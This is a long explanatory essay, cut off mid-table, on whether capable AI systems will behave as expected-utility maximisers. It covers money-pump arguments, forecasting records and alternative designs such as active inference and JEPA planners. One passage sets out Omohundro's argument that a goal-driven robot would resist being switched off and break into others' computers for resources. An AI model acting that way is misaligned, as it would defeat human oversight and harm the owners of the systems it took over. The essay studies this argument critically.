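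Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses pizza toppings instead of fruit and shows that the agent loses money even if it pays a penny for only one exchange and makes the other two for free. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would avoid the loss, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one topping to another. The loss can also be time or effort, in which case no trader is needed to exploit the agent. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and energy driving in a circle.

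### A pump against violations of independence

Pumps against violations of independence need an element of chance. Yudkowsky builds one from the Allais paradox, an experiment in which many people's choices fit no utility function. In his version, people choose between two options in each of two situations:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
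| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. But the second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it, in which heads means getting nothing, so independence requires taking the same option both times. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $5 million is 1, and that of $1 million is x, then taking A in the first choice means that x is more than 0.9. Taking B in the second means that 0.45 is more than 0.5x, so x must be less than 0.9.

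To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to A. In a minute he will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whichever option of the first choice the switch is set to. Before the toss, the agent in effect faces the second choice, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has lost one penny on heads and two on tails, so it would have done better to leave the switch alone in either case.

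This pump works only if the agent decides again after the toss. An agent that planned in advance to leave the switch at B, and kept to its plan, would pay once for something it wanted. Another reply is that people value certainty for its own sake. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings are worth something and that they don't fit the theory, in which a probability only weights a utility. But he doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million, if that money would improve one's life.

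### Probabilities and prices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Later theorists, including Leonard Savage, derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences as well, and the argument from sure losses can help to justify this part of the theory too. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in return for one apple. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. An agent whose probabilities add up to only 0.9 would refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because it would value them at 0.99.

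Yudkowsky's most persuasive example is about a hospital budget and involves no trader or gambling. Robert runs a hospital with a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as he can. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. When no such switch would save more lives, his decisions will look as if he puts a consistent price on a life. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and turn down every option that costs more than $600,000. This is only roughly true when the options are large relative to the budget, because he may not be able to afford the one that saves the most lives per dollar.

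Robert may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea repellent. His decisions don't determine a single price, since $510,000 and $590,000 fit them equally well. The example therefore supports the behaviour claim but not the mechanism claim. Robert also already has a clear aim, which he pursues with a limited budget, and it is less obvious that an AI system will have such an aim.

Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is probably Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics that he doesn't know how to demonstrate simply. Much of his confidence comes from the number of different theorems that point to the same mathematical structure. Some results in Arbital's *Coherence theorems* don't mention losses, and establish only that decisions or beliefs with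 certain properties match a certain mathematical structure. The agreement between theorems is weaker evidence if they share a doubtful assumption.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A money pump shows that an inconsistent agent can lose money, but it doesn't explain how the inconsistency would be removed. Omohundro thinks that competition removes some of it. Traders look for one another's inconsistencies and profit from them, and competing species exploit one another's weaknesses. But this pressure affects only the weaknesses that somebody is exploiting. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. If they had, those that ignored their reflections would have had more offspring.

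An AI that can rewrite its own code could do better, because it can look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), given in 2008, Omohundro argued that such a system would have an incentive to remove every inconsistency, unless doing so took too many resources. He thought this would be true whether its makers started with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, and that almost all sufficiently powerful systems would converge on the same architecture.

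Suppose the fruit-trading agent can inspect its own preferences. It finds the circle, works out that it could lose 3p a round, and deletes its preference for apples over carrots. The remaining preferences put carrots first, bananas second and apples last. Deleting either of the other two preferences would also have broken the circle, but each would have left a different ranking. So even if Omohundro is right, we can predict from his argument only that the agent will end up with a consistent ranking, not which one. The argument also requires the agent to regard the circle as a fault, even though the agent wanted to make every trade in it.

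Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) then moves from the behaviour claim to the mechanism claim, concluding that self-improving systems will tend to represent their goals as explicit utility functions. Programmers may leave an AI's goals buried in a complicated algorithm. The AI will expect its later versions to modify themselves too, and it will want those changes to serve its present goals, so it has a reason to write the goals down clearly and protect them. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them through a chance mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion.

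The theorem doesn't support this step, since an agent could protect its goals in another form, such as a set of rules that leads to the same choices. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies as a key assumption Omohundro's claim that agents will re-express their goals as a utility function. It also finds some of his evidence for self-improvement one-sided. He cites people who want to improve themselves, but people who don't should count as evidence against him.

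Omohundro has always accepted that computing power limits how consistent an agent can be. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he treated how long to think as an economic decision. An agent could in principle think about how to think, and then think about that, but at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. By 2011, according to an abstract published by his company, Self-Aware Systems, he was modelling a fully rational mind that designs a limited one. As their resources increase, the limited minds progress from simple reflexes to learning, deliberation and finally self-improvement. This is weaker than claiming that all powerful systems will be rational, but more believable, because nobody can build a fully rational mind.

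Omohundro cared about the conclusion because he thought it had alarming consequences. A chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games, even though nobody programmed it to resist. More computers would help it play better, so it would also try to break into other people's machines. His *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) lists four such drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so a designer could in principle give the robot other values that outweigh it. The predictions also depend on what the utility function is about. Two robots could both satisfy all four axioms, but one that cares about winning games far into the future has a much stronger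 reason to stay switched on than one that cares only about finishing its current move.

### Looking coherent to people

Yudkowsky made a more guarded version of the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He argued that advanced agents will appear coherent to people. The article begins with an agent that pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where it started, $150 poorer. Nobody needs to know the axioms to see the problem. The agent may notice that it is wasting money, its programmers may fix the fault, or reinforcement learning may favour a policy that keeps the $150.

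However, reinforcement learning will do this only if the waste reduces the reward. In an earlier example, the system that learned from the majority votes of three raters earned full reward by making circular choices. Arbital allows that a very capable agent may keep an inconsistency if its training is sure to overlook it and the agent doesn't later remove it itself.

Perfect consistency also takes too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a theorem is to be true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma is very useful for proving the theorem, and thinking about it leads the agent to answer 40%. These answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is alone. The agent became inconsistent just by thinking further, and even very advanced agents will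 sometimes do this.

Arbital therefore claims that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced agent before it happens. If an inconsistency is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent can find it too, and if it is large enough for people to care about, it is probably worth removing. This is plausible for an agent much more capable than the people watching it, but less so for early designs, because people may well foresee mistakes that a system of roughly their own ability would miss.

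Arbital also lists several exceptions. Some inconsistencies may do an agent no harm, so removing them isn't worth even a little computing power. Developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. There may also be a better alternative to expected utility that nobody has discovered. Because there are so many possible designs, Arbital considers it very likely that at least some highly capable ones escape the argument, which makes this version a forecast rather than a claim of necessity. It advises developers not to let a system's safety depend on the system becoming consistent.

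### Three premises

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales reconstructed the argument with three premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose cognitive abilities are at least roughly comparable to people's, will not be open to such losses.
- Informativeness: knowing that these systems will act as if maximising expected utility helps people to make useful predictions about what they will do.

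If exploitability and avoidance are both true, general AI systems will satisfy the axioms and so, by the theorem, will act as if maximising expected utility. The usual argument for avoidance is that developers, market competition and AI itself will all tend to make these systems more competent, and that being open to sure losses makes a system less competent. The conclusion doesn't depend on informativeness, but would be of little use without it. Bales thinks all three premises are false as they stand, but that weaker versions of the argument may survive.

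Most disputes about the argument concern one of these premises. Some critics deny exploitability, holding that an agent can leave some options unranked, or violate continuity, without facing a sure loss. Others deny avoidance, either because they think the burden of being consistent often outweighs the benefit or because they expect the first general systems to be too unpredictable to fit any theory. Those who object that every behaviour fits some utility function are denying informativeness. Omohundro's claim that agents will write their utility functions down needs a separate defence, because someone could accept all three premises and still doubt it.

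## The view that early AI designs are too unpredictable to support either inference

The arguments from AIXI and from money pumps are both about ideal agents. Someone can accept them and still think that nobody can predict from theory what early designs will be like. On this agnostic view, early designs might maximise reward, expected utility, both or neither, and the theorems are poor evidence about which. The view is about how much people can know in advance, so an early design that happened to fit one of the theories wouldn't refute it.

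### Why the first general systems might take many forms

General ability describes what a system can do, and very different mechanisms can do the same things. An abacus, a box of gears and a microchip can all add, and nobody can tell from a correct sum which one produced it. Human brains are also general, and they evolved without anyone choosing a utility function for them. If many designs could reach general ability, knowing that a system has reached it is weak evidence about how it works or how it was trained.

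Which workable AI design is built first depends on which chips are cheap, what data are available and what a few research teams happen to try, and representation theorems include none of these factors. Progress so far fits this pattern. Genewein and colleagues write that the theory behind AIXI arguably hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They think somebody may build a superintelligent system before theory and practice come together.

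A result about the limit of increasing capability can also be true without being much help in predicting how early designs will behave. Suppose a theorem showed that the share of an agent's choices that are inconsistent approaches zero as its capability, c, grows. One design might choose inconsistently 1/c of the time, and another 50/(c + 49) of the time. Both are always inconsistent when c is 1, and both satisfy the theorem. But when c is 10, the first design is inconsistent in 10% of its choices and the second in 85%, and the second doesn't fall below 1% until c is about 5,000. Someone who knows only the theorem can't tell which of the two an early design will resemble.

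This ignorance may matter in the long run, because early design choices can last. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. In 2017, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, pointed out that this small decision was still a major source of software vulnerabilities. AI systems may pass on their features more directly, because the text and code that one generation produces can become training material for the next. And as the fruit-trading agent showed, there can be several ways to repair an inconsistency, each of which leaves a different ranking. So even if all AI systems eventually become consistent, the first ones may influence the preferences of later ones.

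This last step is probably the least secure, because developers can also abandon a design. Within a few years of the transformer's invention in 2017, they had largely replaced an older family of neural networks for language with it. But the earlier steps don't depend on this one, and they are enough to cast doubt on forecasts about the first systems.

### Two cautious assessments

Bales, who reconstructed the coherence argument, ended up close to this position. He described models of future AI as "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". He doubts that there is a single true model of these systems, and would use expected-utility theory alongside game theory, looser ideas about goals, and theories from cognitive science. He also accepted that if developers build general AI with recognisable descendants of current techniques, people could learn what it will be like from research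 on those techniques.

Daniel Dewey gave a more detailed assessment in 2017, when he reviewed MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design". Dewey had proposed utility-maximising agents as an alternative to AIXI in 2011, and now led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such research. MIRI's work aimed to describe in a complete and principled way how an AI system should reason and decide. For example, the researchers wanted to know how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of, how likely it should consider a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove, and when it can trust a successor more capable than itself. A finished theory might look like a repaired version of AIXI.

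Dewey agreed that AIXI was unsatisfactory and that the questions were real. But he thought it fairly likely that "early advanced AI systems won't be understandable" in such terms, and he had several reasons:

- He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work.
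- Practical systems could at best approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.
- The theory's concepts might simply be the wrong ones. One might be able to describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor, but the description might not help anyone to understand how the network works or when it will fail.

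He put the chance that the research would apply to advanced systems at about 25%, with a question mark. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build safe systems, or 10% after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary. He warned that some of these judgements were probably wrong, but still thought that a 10% chance justified funding some of the work.

Two details make it harder to class Dewey as an agnostic. First, much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017, so greater uncertainty about designs made him more favourable to the theory. Second, he said he would be very surprised if training systems on human examples and feedback turned out not to be useful for early advanced AI. Today's language models, which learned from human writing and then from people's ratings, broadly fit this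 prediction. He based it on the engineering of his time, so his record supports doubts about deriving designs from axioms more than it supports the idea that nobody could have foreseen anything.

### The record on dates

People who favour the agnostic view can also point to the poor record of AI forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a database of 257 statements about AI going back to the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year. These years often differed by fifty or more, and most commonly fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the rest.

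Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because experts tend to do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, while someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out whether they were right. They describe such AI as a hypothetical machine "about whose properties we have but the haziest impression". This is an early statement of the agnostic view, since it applies to the machine's properties as well as its arrival date.

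One of the study's main findings was wrong, however. It reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a column in the spreadsheet that recorded how each person had reached a prediction, which the study had apparently treated as a record of who was an expert. As a result, Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, was in both groups. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the kind of person who made them:

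| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but seem to differ, and the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. The sample may also make researchers as a whole look more optimistic than they were. For example, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the early 1970s, and most of them seem to have thought human-level AI would take until at least 2014, but the study counted his whole survey as one prediction.

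### From dates to designs

People can be wrong about when AI will arrive and right about how it will be designed, or the reverse. An engineer may know exactly what a bridge will look like and be wrong by years about when it will open. Many of the forecasters in the database estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, and they could have been right about the year without any idea of how the AI would work. Armstrong and Sotala put Omohundro's claims about how AI systems will behave in a separate category from the timelines they tested. Their results therefore don't show that the convergence arguments are wrong.

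Some of the reasons for the failures do apply to predictions about design. Nobody gets quick feedback about the design of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress by "grind", which takes only work and money, and progress by insight. Project managers can often predict grind reasonably well, but insight is much harder to predict. In 2012 nobody could say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, even though the problem was precisely stated. With AI, people didn't know which insights were missing, so they could hardly say what a design based on them would look like.

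There is a little direct evidence about designs too. In 1956 the founders of AI research met at Dartmouth College, hoping to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. For decades afterwards, many leading researchers tried to do this by writing explicit rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, argued in the 1960s that much of human intelligence depends on things people can't write down as rules. He underestimated what computers would eventually do, but he was closer to the truth than those researchers on this point, since today's language models learned language from examples.

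Armstrong drew a similar lesson in an interview. He said, as an agnostic would, that "we know very little about the final form an AI would take", so experts committed to a particular approach are likely to go wrong. But he added that people who argue at a more general level are very likely to be right. This should encourage defenders of the coherence argument, which is about as general as an argument about AI can be. His confidence seems excessive. As a sceptical reader pointed out, the timeline study doesn't appear to contain any comparison that favours philosophers, and Dreyfus is only one example.

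### When the path becomes visible

Forecasters can also try to predict when this ignorance will end. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) asks when researchers will have a clear idea of how much more progress general AI requires. In a passage quoted in *New Paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, they compare this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway, which is easier than predicting when it will take off.

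Part of their reasoning builds on a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events that haven't happened yet. Suppose that each year there is the same chance of the path becoming clear, but nobody knows what the chance is. If all rates seemed equally plausible at the start, and a years have gone by without success, then the probability that the path will still be unclear after another t years is

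a / (a + t)

Counting from the Dartmouth meeting, a was 57 years in 2013. The formula then gives a 15% chance that the path would become clear within ten years, a 50% chance that it would within 57 years, and a 10% chance that it would still be unclear after 500 years. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would give less than a 1% chance for the first ten years.

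The formula is a simple Pareto distribution, a type that Fallenstein and Mennen recommended for this problem. Pareto distributions have much of their probability close to the present and a very long tail. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should emphasize plans that would help if general AI came soon more than they had, although they stressed that their evidence was weak. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy later used a more elaborate method of the same kind, based on the time, researchers and computing power that had gone into AI by the end of 2020 without producing general AI. He estimated a probability of about 8% that it would exist by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

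These calculations deliberately ignore the internal workings of AI systems, and that may be their main weakness. Someone who had studied the language models of 2020 might reasonably have given a much higher figure than Davidson did. The calculations do show that agnosticism about designs can stop being justified. A forecaster has little besides general theory to go on until the path to advanced AI is clear, at which point the path becomes evidence about the design.

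### Does the starting point matter?

Defenders of convergence can reply that Omohundro expected self-improving systems to end up with the same architecture whatever design their makers started with. If he is right, we can predict the eventual architecture without knowing which design comes first.

But the speed of convergence also matters. If early designs rewrote themselves into consistent agents within a few weeks, their original form would hardly matter. If the process took decades, people would make most of their important decisions about AI while living with the unpredictable systems. Omohundro's argument also requires a system that can examine and change its own preferences, and an early design may lack that ability or its developers may block it. The reply therefore works fairly well for the long run but doesn't justify predictions about the first systems.

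### Unpredictable doesn't mean safe

Agnosticism weakens the case for expecting AI systems to be harmless as much as it weakens the case for expecting them to resist being switched off or to seize resources, so it is not a reason for reassurance. In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky criticises the related mistake of thinking that no useful safety work is possible yet and so proposing, in effect, to wait for some unspecified sign that general AI is near. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day, even though they knew almost nothing about the aliens.

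Dewey didn't make this mistake. He wrote that people should be very worried about a catastrophe unless they have some description of an advanced system that gives them confidence in it. He and MIRI disagreed about which research would help. Soares thought a serious flaw in a design for general AI would most likely keep the system from working at all, so he didn't assume that an unforeseen flaw would be disastrous.

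### Reducing confusion

Soares and his colleagues also replied that Dewey had judged their research by a standard they weren't trying to meet. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that foundational work is possible now that will make safe systems easier to develop later. MIRI's researchers wanted to become less confused about reasoning and decision-making, as Claude Shannon's theory of information and Alan Turing's theory of computation had made later engineers less confused. This doesn't require a forecast of which design will come first. Soares accepted that AIXI had had little influence, partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. But he thought that probability theory had proved useful in machine learning, and that a good theory of reasoning about unproved mathematics could be useful in the same way.

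In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, Sotala suggested that a theory of ideal agents might be useful in the same limited way as temporal logic, a formal language that programmers can use to state requirements precisely. When several processes in a computer share the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for one another forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to specify, for example, that a process which asks for a resource will eventually get it. The logic doesn't describe the whole program, but it helps them design one that meets the requirement.

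This defence gives up the inference that the agnostic objects to, since a list of requirements isn't a prediction that early designs will meet them. Soares still made one general claim, that any system which reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with both facts it hasn't observed and conclusions it hasn't had time to work out. That seems right, and it is safer than a claim about architecture because it concerns the problem a system faces. But it doesn't remove Dewey's doubt, because a neural network may deal with both kinds of uncertainty in a way that has little in common with the theory. The theory then won't be much help to someone trying to find out why the network has failed.

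### Narrower, but not settled

The most direct reply to the agnostic argument is that it is out of date. In 2012 people could only imagine general AI systems, but now they can study some, and most of the leading ones are large neural networks that learned from human text before further training. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Bales himself, takes a guarded version of this view.

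They also explain why the architecture of human-level AI isn't certain yet. They report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe won't reach human-level AI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training and to use much longer memories. They call these additions evolutions of the current paradigm, and outsiders have some idea of what to expect from them because large research communities are already working on them. A paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, would be more dramatic. They think it would probably come after researchers had exhausted the current approach, and they describe predicting such shifts and their effects as "near impossible".

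Two of the possible shifts that Genewein and colleagues list, pretraining by reinforcement learning and explicit models of the world, would bring AI systems closer to AIXI. Others, such as computing with analogue hardware or with artificial neurons that fire in brief spikes, have no obvious bearing on whether a system maximises anything. The surprises that agnostics warn about could therefore include reinforcement learning replacing every other approach. Genewein and colleagues also think that superintelligence might emerge from a large collective of agents. Even if each agent had consistent preferences, the collective might not, as the circular majority votes of the three raters showed.

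Agnostics usually take the unpredictability of early AI designs as a reason to rely less on theory. Genewein and colleagues argue instead that if nobody can predict the next paradigm, understanding the limits that apply to every paradigm becomes more valuable. This is reasonable where the theory sets a bound, for instance on how quickly any system can learn from data. But a bound only rules out systems that would exceed it, and very different designs can all stay below it.

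## The view that other designs can be equally capable

Some critics of convergence go further than the agnostics and name designs they think could be as capable as a reward or utility maximiser. Such a design is a counterexample only if its choices don't fit a utility function, and it matters for forecasts only if it keeps working on large problems. Few of the proposed designs meet both conditions.

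### Active inference

Karl Friston and others in theoretical neuroscience developed active inference as an account of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent has no separate reward or utility function. Its goal is a probability distribution, g, over possible observations, with high probabilities for the ones it is trying to bring about. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising under g, so the creature puts on a coat.

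The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), which grows as the goal probability shrinks. The agent gives each policy π a score, called its expected free energy, and picks the policy with the lowest:

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, and zₜ is the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly. The first sum is the expected surprise. The second is the information the agent expects to gain, or how much, on average, each observation will change its beliefs about the hidden state. If the agent measured surprise against its own predictions instead of a goal, and placed no value on information, it would do best to sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens.

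The first sum is expected utility in another notation. Let the utility of a history be the sum of its log goal-probabilities:

u = Σ log g(xₜ)

Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, raising e to the power of each utility and rescaling the results to add up to 1 turns any bounded utility function on observations into a goal distribution. An observation with a utility of 2 gets about 7.4 times the goal probability of one with a utility of 0.

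Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, use the same translation for rewards. An agent that simply infers which actions go with reaching its goal tends to assume good luck, so its planning needs to correct for that. They show that the agent maximises expected reward if this correction is made and the information terms are left out. Any real departure from expected utility must therefore come from the value the agent places on information.

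### What the information term adds

Suppose the delivery robot is at its depot and knows that one of two roads is closed, but not which. It can wait, drive down a road at random, or read a sign that names the closed road. Its goal distribution gives 0.60 to delivering the parcel, 0.15 to a quiet depot, 0.12 to each of the two things the sign might say, and 0.01 to getting stuck. If it looks only one step ahead, its options score as follows:

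| Action | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Drive at random | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Read the sign | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The robot would wait at the depot if it scored its options only by expected surprise, but it reads the sign when the score includes the information term. If the sign pointed in a random direction, reading it would provide no information and would score 2.1, so the robot would ignore it.

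An ordinary utility maximiser would also read the sign if it planned two steps ahead, because reading the sign and then taking the open road has a total surprise of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for waiting twice. Like AIXI, the utility maximiser values the information only for its later use, whereas the active inference agent values it directly. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that adding the information term to a naive planner, which expects to learn nothing from future observations, helps to close the gap between it and the best possible reward-maximising policy.

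Strictly speaking, the term is incompatible with expected utility over events in the world. Expected utility is a weighted average, so it is linear in the agent's probabilities. Wei shows that a score including information gain is nonlinear, and he warns that it may distract an agent from its task. But the agent can still be described as maximising expected utility if what it learns counts as part of the outcome. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, prove this for problems in which observing something doesn't change it, such as scanning a bridge for faults but not drilling into it. In these problems, an active inference agent makes exactly the same choices as a planner that maximises reward plus information gained, weighted equally.

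Even this difference can disappear. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), an active inference agent that knows how its actions change the world will, under certain conditions, also maximise expected reward as its goal distribution concentrates on the best outcomes. This makes active inference a weak counterexample to the behaviour claim, since it looks more like expected-utility maximisation with a built-in bonus for curiosity.

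### Evidence from games and robots

Advocates also argue that active inference is the better engineering framework. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward is correct. This is a fair criticism of standard methods but not of expected utility, since Dewey's agents that learn what to value have such doubts and still maximise expected utility.

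The most encouraging results are from small problems. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent from VERSES, a company that develops active inference, which learned ten simple video games in 10,000 steps each. Its average score was higher than those of two strong reinforcement learning systems in six games, level with the better of them in two, and lower than both in two. It had at most 1.6 million parameters, while one of the other systems had 420 million. But its designers had built in assumptions about how objects move and collide, and they hadn't tried it on complicated control tasks. They also confirmed that the other systems improved with more practice in the games where those systems had seemed to learn nothing.

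The information term had mixed effects. In a game called Bounce, AXIOM scored 27 with it and 8 without it. In Cross, it scored −68 with the term and −7 without it. The designers explain that the term can draw the agent towards situations that are informative but costly, which is the distraction Wei warns about.

Cooper and Velasquez found that the benefit of valuing information as well as reward grew with the number of possible states and the number of things a planner could look at, as long as it could plan far enough ahead. In one task, the agent had to find a target hidden in one of 64 squares. A planner that looked two steps ahead and valued only reward succeeded 2.5% of the time, while one that also valued information succeeded 66.5% of the time. The two did equally well when there was only one way to gather information, and in a task with 2,048 possible states, where two steps of planning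 were too few for the information term to help.

In August 2025 VERSES reported that its robot model succeeded in 67% of attempts at three simulated household tasks, compared with 55% for the best alternative. This is still far from general ability. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) favours active inference but says it has "not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". It argues that most attempts to apply active inference have rediscovered familiar methods of exploration. The paper builds active inference into an existing kind of reinforcement learning, which makes it less of a rival.

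### Planning with a designed cost

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes a different replacement for reinforcement learning. The system first learns a world model by turning what it sees into a compact representation and predicting how that representation will change, rather than predicting every pixel of a video. Designs of this kind are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in its world model and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty might be the distance between the predicted result and a representation of the goal, and designers can add further penalties for things the system should avoid.

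A cost is a utility with a minus sign, so a planner that minimises cost using a perfect world model maximises utility. It may not maximise expected utility when the outcome is uncertain but the model predicts only a single result. Suppose one movement of a robot arm is equally likely to leave a cup 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right of its target, while another always leaves it 2 cm away. A planner that predicts the average position will expect the first movement to put the cup exactly on target, and will choose it. If the cost is the distance from the target, an agent that averages the costs will compare 10 with 2 and choose the second. The first planner isn't maximising expected utility, but it is also making a mistake. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution, from which a planner could calculate the expected cost. As this design gets better at handling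 uncertainty, it may therefore come closer to maximising expected utility.

LeCun's design also fits the mechanism claim better than most systems trained by reinforcement learning do, because it contains an explicit cost function and computes with it. He mainly rejects the training claim.

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end.

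So far the evidence for LeCun's alternative is modest. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), by Destrade, Bounou and colleagues including LeCun, reports that the ability of these models to support planning "remains limited". The researchers improved it by training the representation so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. This worked on simple control tasks. However, an estimate of the remaining cost is a value function, a central idea in reinforcement learning. In June, Tech Times reported that new work by researchers associated with LeCun had found current models still brittle.

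### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design a bridge, and another check the design. Other services would develop new ones when people needed them. Drexler argued that such a collection could eventually do anything a general agent can do, including AI research, without any part having goals beyond its task.

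Drexler's proposal has no single decision rule. A route-planning service might maximise expected utility over journeys, but he argues that the system as a whole need not act like a utility maximiser. This is plausible because, as in the example of the three raters, a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. His proposal mainly challenges the assumption that there will be a single agent for the theorems to describe.

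Developments since 2019 have supported Drexler's proposal only in part. Developers do build systems in which many AI programs divide up a job. But Drexler expected specialised services to do most of the work, and a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. General training also helps with specific tasks, which weakens the case for keeping the services narrow. Developers can still give a general model a bounded task, and that may be the most useful part of the proposal today.

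### Agents with absolute constraints

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes agents that refuse certain acts however much good would come of them. The difficulty is risk. An agent that must never take any risk of killing someone could not drive to the shops, while one that avoids only certain killing could take terrible risks. Barrington's rule has three steps:

- Calculate how badly each act is expected to violate the agent's duties.
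- Round that figure, so that very small risks become zero.
- Choose the act with the least rounded violation, and use ordinary expected value to break ties.

Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing someone is −0.01, which rounds to zero. Barrington uses a similar case to show that this rounding rule isn't expected-value maximisation. In that case, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

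| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

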